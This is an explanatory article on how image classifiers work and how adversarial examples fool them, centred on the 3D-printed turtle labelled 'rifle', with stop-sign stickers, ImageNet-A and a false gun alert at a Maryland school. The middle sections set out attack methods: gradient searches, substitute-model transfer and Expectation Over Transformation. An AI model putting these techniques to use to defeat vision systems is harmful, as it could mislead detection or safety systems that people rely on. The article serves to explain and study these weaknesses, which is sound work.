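# Why a misclassified image, such as a 3D-printed turtle read as a rifle, is hard to explain and hard to fix in deep learning

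## How does an image classifier arrive at a label?

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "turtle", "rifle" or "espresso". Nearly all current classifiers are deep neural networks, which perform a long series of simple arithmetic operations using numbers learned from labelled photographs rather than set by a programmer. They are accurate on ordinary photos but also make mistakes no person would make. In 2017 a group at MIT 3D-printed a toy turtle that a standard classifier labelled "rifle" from most angles. Explaining this mistake and fixing it are both harder than they look, and both depend on the arithmetic that turns a photo into a label.

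### From pixels to scores

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers. Birchfield's *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a greyscale image as a grid in which each point, or pixel, holds a brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A colour image needs three such grids, for red, green and blue. Many classifiers take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so their only input for one photo is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

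The basic operation on the list is a weighted sum: multiply each number by a weight, add up the products, and add a constant. A lecture slide from Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, works this through for a picture of only four pixels, with brightnesses 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, with a constant of 3.2, so the score for "dog" is

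1.5 × 56 + 1.3 × 231 + 2.1 × 24 + 0 × 2 + 3.2 = 437.9

"Cat" has weights of 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and a constant of 1.1, and scores −96.8. "Ship" scores 60.75 (the slide shows 61.95 because it leaves out the constant). The classifier doesn't check for ears or fur; it labels this picture "dog" because these weights give "dog" the largest sum.

Scores like these can be any size and can be negative, so most classifiers finish with a function called softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. If $z_k$ is the score for label $k$, its probability is

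$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

A textbook chapter, Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, has an example with three labels and gentler scores:

| Label | Score | *e* to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.0 | 2.72 | 21% |
| Chicken | 2.2 | 9.03 | 69% |
| Dog | 0.3 | 1.35 | 10% |

The percentages must add up to 100% over the labels on the list, so even a photo of something not on the list, such as a giraffe, comes out as some mixture of cat, chicken and dog. The 69% is the output of a formula, so one has to test whether the classifier is right 69 times out of 100 when it gives that figure.

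A single layer of weighted sums makes a poor classifier because it can only separate labels with flat boundaries. A deep network therefore puts many layers between the pixels and the scores. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's results and then applies a simple nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative results with zero. Without this function, any stack of layers would reduce to a single layer of weighted sums.

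The classifier in the turtle case was InceptionV3, which Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues built at Google and described in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015). It takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, slightly larger than usual, with three colour values per pixel, or 268,203 numbers in all. The first of its 42 layers has 32 sets of 27 weights, one weight for each colour value in a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, and applies every set to patch after patch across the picture. The last layer computes 1,000 weighted sums, one for each label, from 2,048 numbers produced by the layers before it. Labelling one picture takes about five billion multiplications and additions. InceptionV3 has 23.9 million weights, according to the table of ready-trained models for Keras, a widely used programming library.

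Researchers use the term "learned features" for the patterns that these in-between numbers respond to. Developers of older vision systems chose the features themselves, for instance a histogram of the colours in the picture, and could inspect each one and know what it measured. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) pointed out that because a deep network learns its features in training, the resulting computation can be hard to interpret.

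### Where the weights come from

Nobody types in 23.9 million weights. Training sets them, and training needs labelled photos.

The best-known collection is ImageNet. Its classification version has 1,000 labels, with 1,281,167 photos for training, 50,000 for validation (checking a model during development) and 100,000 for the final test. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* how they gathered candidate photos from Flickr and search engines, then paid online workers to compare each photo with a definition and say whether it showed the object. Several workers voted on each photo, with more votes for difficult labels. When the team checked 1,500 of the test photos by hand, it found five wrong labels. Some labels are very specific, including 120 breeds of dog and five kinds of turtle. For classification, each photo has one label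 for the whole picture, and nobody marks which part shows the object or which features identify it.

CIFAR-10, by Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, is much smaller. It has 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 numbers), with ten labels such as "airplane" and "truck". Training uses 50,000 of the images and testing uses the other 10,000. Models train on it quickly, so it is convenient for experiments that would take too much computation on ImageNet.

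Training also needs a measure, called the loss, of how wrong the network is on a given photo. The usual choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. If the picture in the table above really shows a chicken, the loss is 0.37. If it shows a dog, to which the network gave only 10%, the loss is 2.30.

The gradient lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient in one pass, working backwards from the loss through the layers. For the chicken picture, the rate for each score is the predicted probability minus the correct value (1 for chicken, 0 for the others), which gives 0.21 for cat, −0.31 for chicken and 0.10 for dog. Raising the chicken score and lowering the other two would therefore reduce the loss. The rate for a weight is the rate for its score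 times the number that weight multiplies. If a pixel has the value 0.5 (on a scale from 0 to 1), the weight that links it to "dog" has a rate of 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05. With a step size of 0.1, training would lower that weight by 0.005.

Stochastic gradient descent, as the lecture note *Machine Learning (2025)* describes it, takes a small batch of training photos, averages their gradients, moves all the weights a little in the direction opposite to that average, and repeats with another batch. The training of InceptionV3 used batches of 32 photos and went through the whole collection 100 times, or about four million batches in total.

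The developers chose the network's settings, or hyperparameters, which include the number and arrangement of the layers, the loss, and the step size, or learning rate. *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) explains, for a much smaller network, that a small learning rate makes training slow and a large one can make it overshoot. For InceptionV3 the rate began at 0.045 and shrank by 6% every second pass through the photos. Szegedy and colleagues (2015) also changed the training target from 100% for the correct label to 90.01%, with the rest spread evenly over the other 999 labels, to keep the network from becoming too confident. The error rate fell by about 0.2 percentage points. They had reasons for such choices but called their general design principles "speculative", and they judged a setting by whether it raised accuracy.

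Neither these settings nor the finished program contains anything about turtles. The Keras documentation has a twelve-line example that loads another ImageNet network, ResNet50, gives it a photo and prints the three most probable labels: Indian elephant 0.83, tusker 0.11, African elephant 0.06. The word "elephant" occurs in the program only in the photo's file name. Any concept of an elephant that the network has is in its weights, a file of about 25 million numbers. The same is true of turtles in InceptionV3. The code has no rule such as "a shell and four flippers make a turtle" that a programmer could read, or correct when the network labels a turtle a rifle.

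A finished classifier is usually scored by its top-1 accuracy, the share of test photos for which its most probable label is the right one. The copy of InceptionV3 used for the turtle in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) has a top-1 accuracy of 78.0% on ImageNet. That means roughly 11,000 mistakes on 50,000 validation photos, none of them altered to fool the network. In about seven out of ten of these mistakes, the right label is among the network's next four guesses. Larger networks do better, and the most accurate one listed by the Keras software library reaches 86.7% with 350.1 million weights.

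### Turning the gradient on the picture

Backpropagation can compute gradients for the input as well as the weights in the same backward pass. For each pixel, the gradient is the rate at which a chosen score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.

In the four-pixel example, brightening the second pixel by one unit raises the "dog" score by 1.3 and lowers the "cat" score by 0.5, because those are the weights on that pixel. In a deep network, these rates differ from picture to picture and can't be read directly from the weights, but one backward pass computes all 268,203 of them. Training adjusts the weights to make the right label more probable for a fixed set of photos, but someone who wants a wrong label can leave the weights unchanged and adjust the pixels instead.

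Two groups showed in 2013 how well this works. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradients to get malicious PDF files past malware detectors. Their paper, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, appeared at a conference in 2013 and online four years later. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues changed photos so slightly that people could hardly see a difference, and an ImageNet network labelled all of them "ostrich". They named such inputs adversarial examples.

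An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong while people still see what it is. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the change as "small but intentionally worst-case". Being worst-case matters as much as being small. Szegedy and colleagues (2013) compared deliberate changes with random ones on handwritten digits. When they added so much random noise that the digits were hardly readable, the network still got 51% of them right. Deliberate changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to 0%.

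The attacker may want any wrong label at all or one in particular. In the second case the desired label is the target class, which for the turtle was "rifle". Athalye and colleagues write the standard version of the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{x'} \; \log P(y_t \mid x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert < \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $x'$ is the altered one, and $y_t$ is the target class. The attacker looks for the picture that makes the target class most probable while staying within the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the maximum allowed distance from the original.

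A budget, or limit on how much an image may be changed, requires a way to measure distance. Two measures are common for images. The maximum-change distance is the largest change to any single number in the list that represents the image. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. If someone changes every pixel of a four-pixel grayscale picture by 3, the maximum change is 3 and the Euclidean distance is 6. If they change only one pixel, by 6, both distances are 6. The two measures can differ much more on a full-size picture. Changing each of its 150,528 numbers by one step out of 255 gives a maximum change of 1, the smallest possible in whole steps, but a Euclidean distance of about 388.

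Neither distance measures what people notice. A photo shifted one pixel to the left looks the same, but both distances from the original can be large. Biggio and colleagues wanted the distance to reflect the attacker's effort or cost, and for spam they suggested counting the altered words. For photos, researchers use the two distances above mostly because they are easy to compute and to compare between papers.

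In the search procedure that Biggio and colleagues used, the attacker computes the gradient with respect to the input and takes a small step in the direction that favours the wrong label. If the step goes over the budget, the attacker moves the input back to the edge of what the budget allows. The attacker repeats this until further steps bring almost no gain. The procedure is close to the training loop, but it changes the input instead of the weights.

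All this assumes white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the weights and can compute how each pixel affects each score. Anyone can get this access to InceptionV3 because the trained network is free to download. An attacker without white-box access can collect similar data, label it by querying the target model, train a substitute model on it, and attack the substitute. This often works because adversarial examples made for one model tend to fool others, a property called transfer.

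Ordinary accuracy doesn't measure how well a model withstands attacks, so researchers also report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated budget. A weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is, and a stronger one can only lower the figure, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value. *RobustBench* (2020), the most widely used benchmark of this kind according to *VanillaBench* (2026), started from the observation that published evaluations often overestimated robustness. It tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks, and invites outsiders to submit stronger attacks designed for a particular model. A robust accuracy figure is hard to interpret if it predates such tests or is reported without its budget.

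## How was a toy turtle made to read as a rifle?

A gradient attack directly changes the pixel values that enter a classifier. When the classifier labels a photo of a real object, a camera produces those values, and nearly all of them change whenever the camera moves or the light shifts. In 2017 researchers disagreed about whether an adversarial example could still fool a classifier after such changes, and that disagreement led to the turtle.

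### The objection about moving cameras

In an early test, reported in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed altered photos, photographed the prints with a phone and fed the results to an Inception classifier. The classifier still mislabeled a large fraction of them, although the attack made no allowance for the camera. The setup helped the attack, because the team printed guide codes with each picture and used them to straighten and crop the phone photo back into a square of the original size. According to a review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), such prints seem to work only when they are right in front of the camera, with small variations in light, distance and angle.

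Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that self-driving cars were in little danger. They photographed stop signs from a car and altered the photos to fool a detector, a program that finds and labels objects in a scene. Then they printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances. With one of their three methods of altering the photos, the detector found 29% of the altered signs and 65% of the unaltered ones from 0.5 metres. From 1.5 metres, it found 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones, so the alteration made almost no difference.

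The evidence was weaker than the paper's title suggested. At 1.5 metres the detector also missed most of the unaltered signs, and one attack on a separate traffic-sign classifier worked better from 1.5 metres than from 0.5. But Lu and colleagues were right to ask whether anyone could make an example that fooled a network under most viewing conditions. If not, they thought adversarial examples might be no more than "a curiosity with little practical impact".

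Andrew Ilyas, then a second-year student at MIT, didn't believe the claim. In *Why did my classifier just mistake a turtle for a rifle?*, an article from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), he recalled holing up in the student center with Anish Athalye, Logan Engstrom and Jessy Lin to design an experiment that would refute it. They had no professor as a co-author and published as "LabSix", after Course 6, MIT's name for its electrical engineering and computer science degree. Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kevin Kwok wrote the turtle paper.

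Athalye (2017) accepted half of the objection in *Robust adversarial inputs*, an OpenAI post published about a week after the stop-sign claim. He showed a cat photo that he had altered so that InceptionV3 labelled it "desktop computer". Enlarging the photo by a factor of 1.002 brought back the label "tabby cat". That stretches a picture 299 pixels wide by about six-tenths of a pixel.

### Averaging over many views

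Athalye's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples* works through both the failure and the repair on another cat photo, with "guacamole" as the target class. The ordinary search could change each pixel value by at most 2 out of 255. Based on the loss that the program prints, the probability of "guacamole" was about 1.5% after 10 steps, 56% after 20 and more than 99% after 100. People can't tell the result from the original photo. The attack failed when Athalye rotated the picture by 22.5 degrees.

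This is unsurprising because the search's objective evaluates a single view of the picture, so a pattern that works only in that view scores as well as one that works in all of them.

The remedy from Athalye and colleagues is Expectation Over Transformation, or EOT. A transformation here is anything that happens to the picture on its way to the classifier, such as a rotation, a zoom, dimmer light or camera noise. The attacker sets a range for each and draws from those ranges at random. If $T$ is the whole distribution and $t$ is one random draw from it, then $t(x')$ is the altered picture as the classifier receives it on one occasion. The attacker's problem becomes

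$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big] < \epsilon$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}$ means the average over transformations $t$ drawn at random from $T$. The small $t$ in $y_t$ still stands for "target", not a transformation. The attacker now wants the target class to be probable on average over all the views, and $\epsilon$ limits how different the altered and original versions look, on average, after the transformation.

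Using the logarithm of the probability pushes the search to improve the views in which the attack fails badly. Suppose the classifier gives "rifle" a probability of 99% from the left and 1% from the right with one pattern, and 50% from both sides with another. The average probability is the same, but the average logarithm is −2.3 for the first pattern and −0.7 for the second, so the second scores higher.

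The program can't compute an average over infinitely many views exactly, so it estimates one. At each step it samples a few new transformations, computes a gradient for each, and changes the picture slightly in the direction of the average gradient. Training a classifier similarly uses a new batch of photos at each step.

For the cat, Athalye averaged over 10 random rotations per optimization step, up to 45 degrees either way, for 300 steps. The average loss fell to 0.002, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.8%. The classifier still labeled the picture "guacamole" with high confidence after the 22.5-degree turn that had made the first version fail. He had also raised the limit on how much each pixel could change from 2 levels to 8, so this demonstration doesn't show how much of the improvement came from averaging.

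A comparison in the first draft of the paper, which Athalye wrote with Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, does separate them. The aim was to make a tabby cat read as "oil filter" at every zoom level from 1x to 5x, with the same budget for three methods:

- The ordinary search produced a picture that worked only at 1x.
- A search over five fixed zooms (1x, 2x, 3x, 4x and 5x) produced a picture that worked at those five and failed in between.
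- EOT, with zooms drawn at random from the whole range, produced a picture that worked throughout.

The middle result shows that adding more views to the objective isn't enough if the list is fixed, because the search can fit those views without fitting any others.

### From a picture to a toy

An attacker can alter a flat picture that a camera records, but with a toy the attacker controls the texture, the coloured pattern wrapped around the shape, and the classifier receives photos of the toy from various sides. The gradient measures how each pixel in a photo affects the score for "rifle", but the attacker needs to know how each point on the texture affects it.

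Rendering software can draw a 3D model from any angle, but it is complicated, and computing gradients through all of it would be hard. Athalye and colleagues avoided this by using the renderer only to find out which texture points appear in which pixels for a given pose. Once that is fixed, the picture depends on the texture in a very simple way:

$$t(x) = Mx + b$$

Here $x$ is the texture as a list of numbers. $M$ is a large table of weights, nearly all of them zero, that links texture points to pixels in this pose. $b$ contains everything that doesn't depend on the texture, such as the background.

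A pixel halfway between two texture points with red values of 0.8 and 0.4 has a red value of 0.6, because its row in $M$ has a weight of 0.5 for each of those points and zero for all others. If the gradient for that pixel is 0.2, each of the two texture points gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A background pixel has a row of zeros, so it adds nothing to the texture's gradient. The turtle's belly gets no gradient from a view of its shell, but random poses soon bring the belly into view. Changes in lighting fit the same formula, because they multiply all the pixel values by a number or add a constant.

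The other change concerns visibility. Distances between red, green and blue values are a poor guide to what people notice, so the team measured the change in LAB, a colour space in which equal distances look like roughly equal differences. They also replaced the fixed budget with a penalty, which is easier to compute. The final formula is

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x')) - \lambda \, \lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x)) \rVert_2^2\Big]$$

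The first term favours textures that make the target class probable in a random view. The second penalises the visible colour difference between the altered and original object in the same view, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A high $\lambda$ keeps the turtle looking like the original, and a low one lets the search change the colours more to fool the network. In simulation, the team tried a few preset values of $\lambda$ for each object. The object's shape and the network's weights stay fixed.

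For objects that they meant to print, Athalye and colleagues drew the transformations from these ranges, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1:

| What varied | Range |
|---|---|
| Rotation of the object | any |
| Camera distance | 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Shift across or up and down | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Background | solid colours, each channel from 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Brightness, multiplied by | 0.5 to 2.0 |
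| Brightness, shifted by | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Each colour channel, multiplied by | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Each colour channel, shifted by | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Random noise (standard deviation) | 0 to 0.1 |

The rows on colour channels are there mostly because of the printer. The team used a commercial full-colour 3D printing process, and its colours came out noticeably wrong and varied from print to print. They made the pattern tolerate these errors instead of correcting them. They expected that a more accurate printer would have allowed a smaller change.

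The farthest simulated camera is only 20% farther away than the nearest, while Lu and colleagues tripled the distance in their stop-sign experiment. The cat that was classified as "oil filter" from 1x to 5x is therefore a better answer to that experiment than the turtle, which addresses the part of the objection about angles.

### The results

The team first tested flat pictures, using the first 1,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. They gave each image a random target class and used EOT to alter it over random changes of scale, rotation (up to 22.5 degrees either way), position, brightness and noise. Then they tested each altered image under 1,000 new random transformations. InceptionV3 gave the target label 96.4% of the time on average, and 80.1% of the time for the worst image. Under the same transformations, it labeled the unaltered images correctly only 70.0% of the time.

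Simulated 3D objects were harder. Across 200 combinations of object and target class, each tested in 100 random poses, the classifier gave the target label in an average of 83.4% of poses. The version of the paper that Athalye and colleagues posted in October 2017, when the press picked up the story, had 100 such combinations and an average of 84.0%. Most of the textures worked very well, but the worst did not produce the target label in any of its 100 poses.

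Then they printed a turtle and a baseball. They photographed each one 100 times while walking around it and moving it up and down. They counted any of ImageNet's five turtle labels as correct for the turtle.

| Printed object | Target class | Labelled as target | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered turtle | rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Altered baseball | espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

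The researchers also printed both objects with their original textures, and InceptionV3 labelled those correctly in every photo. This shows that the network could recognise a plastic turtle. The photographers chose the viewpoints by hand, and the paper doesn't call them random, so the percentages, such as the 82% measured on those 100 photos, are only a loose guide to what another set would give.

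The background made little difference. LabSix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017) includes photos of the objects in settings that should have helped the classifier, such as underwater for the turtle and in a mitt for the baseball, but the network still mislabeled them.

Athalye told Digital Trends' *That turtle is a gun!* that the team picked both "rifle" and "espresso" at random from the list of classes, and could have made the objects classify as anything else. The simulations support the second claim for most combinations of object and target, but not all. With a different draw, the same turtle might have been classified as a teapot, and it would probably have been much less famous.

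When the attack failed, the classifier tended to choose a label related to the target. After "rifle", the most common label for the turtle was "revolver", followed by "holster" and "assault rifle". ImageNet treats "rifle" and "assault rifle" as separate labels, so some of the 16% in the table are gun labels that didn't count as successes. The baseball was often labeled "coffee" or "bakery". The search targeted only one label for each object, but the pattern it found also raised the scores of related labels. This suggests that the pattern works through learned features that several gun labels share, rather than through a quirk in the final sum for "rifle".

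### What the attack needed

EOT needs white-box access, which anyone has to InceptionV3 but not to a network whose owner keeps the weights private. All the percentages above are for InceptionV3. In *Why Google's Artificial Intelligence Confused a Turtle for a Rifle*, a Fortune article, Vanian (2017) reported Athalye's remark that image-recognition tools from Microsoft and the University of Oxford had also stumbled. Athalye guessed that Facebook's and Amazon's would too, because they were similar. The paper has no figures for any of these tools, so the turtle is good evidence about InceptionV3 but only weak evidence about other networks.

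Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that some of their examples have noticeable alterations, although Vanian wrote that the human eye couldn't make out any of them. A 3D object generally needs a larger change than a flat picture because one texture has to work from every side. The researchers required only that a person could still clearly identify the original object. That is enough here, since a turtle with odd colours on its shell is still plainly a turtle.

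The method is also not guaranteed to work outside the chosen range of transformations. If that range is too wide for the permitted change to the texture, no texture will fool the classifier across all of it. Athalye and colleagues give the extreme example of a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, which would erase the effect of any texture. The classifier labelled each photo separately, so the experiment did not test a system that combines many video frames before deciding, as a car might.

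### How the turtle became a stock example

The claim that the turtle read as a rifle "from every angle" came from the people who made it. A picture caption in the October 2017 paper describes a turtle altered to classify as a rifle "at every viewpoint", but a table a few pages later gives the rate as 82%. LabSix used the same phrase in its announcement and added that the baseball read as an espresso "at every angle", though it did so in only 59 of 100 photos. MIT CSAIL's *Fooling neural networks w/3D-printed objects* also told the public that the labels held no matter what the angle.

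Quartz's *There's a glaring mistake in the way AI looks at the world* reported a success rate of over 90% for the turtle and nearly 100% for the method on printed objects. Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, later dated the experiment to 2018, the year of the conference paper, and said the turtle fooled Google's Cloud Vision, a commercial service. The turtle was in fact made to fool InceptionV3, a different Google system. Cloud Vision was the target of a separate experiment, described in Morris (2017), *How Google AI Was Tricked Into Thinking This Photo of Machine Guns*, in which MIT students altered a photo of four machine guns until the service labelled it as probably a helicopter. The mix-up matters because making the turtle required access to the model's weights, and outsiders can't download Cloud Vision's.

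Many writers used the turtle to show how poorly neural networks are understood. MIT CSAIL's statement calls the networks a black box because their developers don't know exactly how they work or how someone could fool them. Athalye told Quartz that adversarial examples show "we really don't understand what's going on", and in Vanian's article he calls the networks "somewhat mysterious". Scientific American's *When AI Steers Us Astray* (March 2018) opened with the turtle, discussed how hard it is to work out what went wrong inside a network, and presented a new debugging tool. It also imagined a robot police officer or soldier making "such an error". In October 2019, MIT Technology Review illustrated *Military artificial intelligence can be easily and dangerously fooled* with a picture of a turtle and a rifle, although the article begins with an attack on a Tesla.

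The classifier labelled the ordinary printed turtle correctly every time. It made the error only after four people used the network's own weights to search for a texture that would produce it. Shorter retellings could easily lead a reader to think the classifier had misread an ordinary toy. MIT CSAIL's statement, which was more careful on this than much of what followed, said there was no evidence that anyone was doing this in the real world, that 3D printing was tedious and expensive, and that airport X-ray machines would make it very hard to disguise a bomb this way. Ilyas later described research on adversarial examples as being about "the worst case instead of the average case". The 82% success rate was for a texture designed to cause the error, so it doesn't estimate how often a classifier will mistake an ordinary turtle for a gun.

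The turtle was read as a "rifle" rather than a "teapot" because the team drew "rifle" at random and optimised for it. They could not explain why this particular texture worked. Vanian wrote that the altered turtle shared "unknown characteristics" with an image of a rifle, and the method doesn't help identify them. For each point on the shell, the gradient shows which way to shift the colour to make "rifle" more probable, but not what the network is detecting there.

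## Does this happen in ordinary use, and to current models?

Four people designed the turtle's texture to fool InceptionV3, but image models also mislabel clear, unaltered photos in ordinary use. In October 2025, a gun-detection system at a Maryland high school raised an alert over a teenager with a bag of Doritos, and police arrived with guns drawn.

These cases are evidence for different things. An engineered example like the turtle proves that some input fools the model and shows how reliably it does so. A collection of unaltered photos that models get wrong shows what kinds of scenes they handle badly. An incident like the one in Maryland shows the harm a mistake can cause, which depends on what people do with the output as well as on the model. Working out how often a model fails also requires knowing how many images it got right, which stories about failures usually leave out.

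### A stop sign with stickers

People have engineered objects other than the turtle to be misread. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) got a road-sign classifier to read a real stop sign as a speed-limit sign by putting black and white stickers on it. Like the search behind the turtle, theirs looked for a pattern that would keep working as the viewpoint and other physical conditions changed.

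In the lab, the classifier gave the sign the intended wrong label in 100% of the images. When the sign was filmed from a moving vehicle, the classifier gave the wrong label in 84.8% of the video frames, so a majority vote over the whole recording would also have been wrong. The turtle's makers tested only separate photos, not video.

A car needs a detector, though, which searches a whole scene for signs, rather than a classifier that only chooses between road signs. Lu and colleagues, who had already doubted that altered signs would fool a moving car, obtained the Eykholt group's data and found that the signs did not fool standard detectors of the time (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, 2017). Both results can be true, because a classifier is easier to fool than a detector. The stickers are therefore strong evidence that classifiers can be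 fooled, but only weak evidence that cars can be.

Later attackers moved the pattern off the object. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) points out that the turtle and stop sign attacks require altering every object to be misread, in a way that people can see on inspection. The paper instead uses a dotted sticker on the camera.

### Photos that nobody altered

InceptionV3 gets about 22% of ordinary ImageNet photos wrong, but some of those mistakes are forgivable, since the labels include 120 breeds of dog. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) looked for serious mistakes on images that nobody had engineered to cause them. They kept 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, chosen so that any confusion between them would be egregious, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle. This ruled out minor confusions, such as taking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier.

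For each label they downloaded photos from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, a site where users post and identify wildlife. Two versions of the network ResNet-50 then labelled ten crops of each photo. The team discarded a photo if either version got any crop right or gave the correct label more than 15% probability. They allowed each particular confusion, such as a cat labelled as a lynx, to appear at most 15 times, so that no single confusion would fill the collection. Finally, graduate students picked out clear photos that showed only one of the objects.

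Of the 81,413 photos downloaded for dragonflies, 8,925 remained after the ResNet-50 filter, 1,452 after the limit on repeated confusions, and 80 after the hand selection. The whole collection, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photos.

These photos were selected because ResNet-50 misclassified them, so its near-zero score on them doesn't measure how often it fails on dragonflies in general. The 8,925 photos that both versions misclassified on every crop are a better clue, at about 11% of the downloaded dragonfly photos. Some of those photos may have had a wrong label or an insect too small to see, but the 11% also leaves out many of the network's errors, because the filter removed a photo if just one of its ten crops was classified correctly.

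What the filter could not guarantee is that other networks would fail on the same photos, and they did:

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17% |
| ResNet-152 (a deeper version) | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50, first trained on about 14 million photos | 11.41% |
| ResNet-152 with redesigned "Res2Net" blocks | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base (a vision transformer) | 28.2% |
| Graduate students on the project (estimate) | about 90% |

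On ordinary photos with the same 200 labels, classifiers usually score 90% or more. The DeiT result matters most for the argument because DeiT is a vision transformer, with a quite different design from the networks used to filter the photos. Hendrycks and colleagues note that attacks on individual pixels mostly transfer only between models of the same family. Their photos, however, caused errors in every family they tried, so the weakness can't be specific to ResNet-50.

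The team looked through tens of thousands of candidate images and described the errors that networks tended to make. Some networks applied a label too broadly, such as labelling thin radiating lines as a harvestman, a long-legged relative of the spider. Others seemed to rely on the background. Because each training photo has one label for the whole picture, a network can learn to associate snow with "shovel", wood with "nail" and a hummingbird feeder with "hummingbird". In one set of pictures of a swimming alligator, the label changed between "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel" from picture to picture. These are impressions from looking at many failures, not counts, and the collection doesn't show which cause is the most common.

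Training on examples of the failures didn't help much. After further training on 80% of ImageNet-A, or six thousand photos, ResNet-50 still got under 2% of the remaining photos right.

A companion set, ImageNet-O, has 2,000 photos of things that are not on the classifier's list of labels. It includes only photos to which ResNet-50 gave a listed label with high confidence. On this set, its confidence scores separated unknown objects from known ones no better than chance. As with ImageNet-A, the selection was biased against ResNet-50, but the other networks in the comparison did only a little better.

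Misclassifications caused by unusual poses fall somewhere between the engineered and the natural. In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn and colleagues changed only how familiar objects were turned in 3D space, not their colours. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the method as an attack in which the attacker may choose any pose, however unusual, and uses the network's weights to find one that makes the network fail. The networks were easy to fool this way.

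Because the attacker uses the weights, this is a search for the worst case, as it was for the turtle. But the result is an ordinary object in an odd position, such as a vehicle on its side, which can also occur without an attacker. This can happen in an accident, when it is especially important for a car's camera to recognise the vehicle ahead. The turtle's particular texture is very unlikely to end up on a factory-made toy by chance.

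### The alert at Kenwood High School

Kenwood High School is in Baltimore County, Maryland, where the schools use Omnilert, a commercial system that searches frames from more than 7,000 existing security cameras for guns. When it finds a possible gun, it raises an alert, which school safety staff are supposed to confirm or cancel before anyone calls the police.

On 20 October 2025, sixteen-year-old Taki Allen was sitting outside the school with friends after football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline, and a later lawsuit adds the dispatch time:

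| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety managers and a police official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:21 p.m. | Police dispatch officers (according to the lawsuit) |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

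Officers pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him, he told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. They found a Doritos bag. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, four students alleged that officers ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* reports that police detained four and searched one. No court has ruled on the allegations.

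The official timeline leaves out a review by Omnilert's own monitoring team. A company spokesperson told The Banner that the team looked at the image before the school did, verified it as a gun and passed it on. The second review caught the mistake and the alert was cancelled, but the principal acted on the cancelled alert, and police arrived about seventeen minutes after the cancellation.

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated how that happened. The Banner reported that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and enlarged the picture on a phone. The inspector general thought that zooming in could make someone miss the cancellation text. The principal said she noticed the text only after police had cleared the grounds. The students' lawyer says instead, in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI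 system mistook chips*, that the principal overrode the cancellation. Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department.

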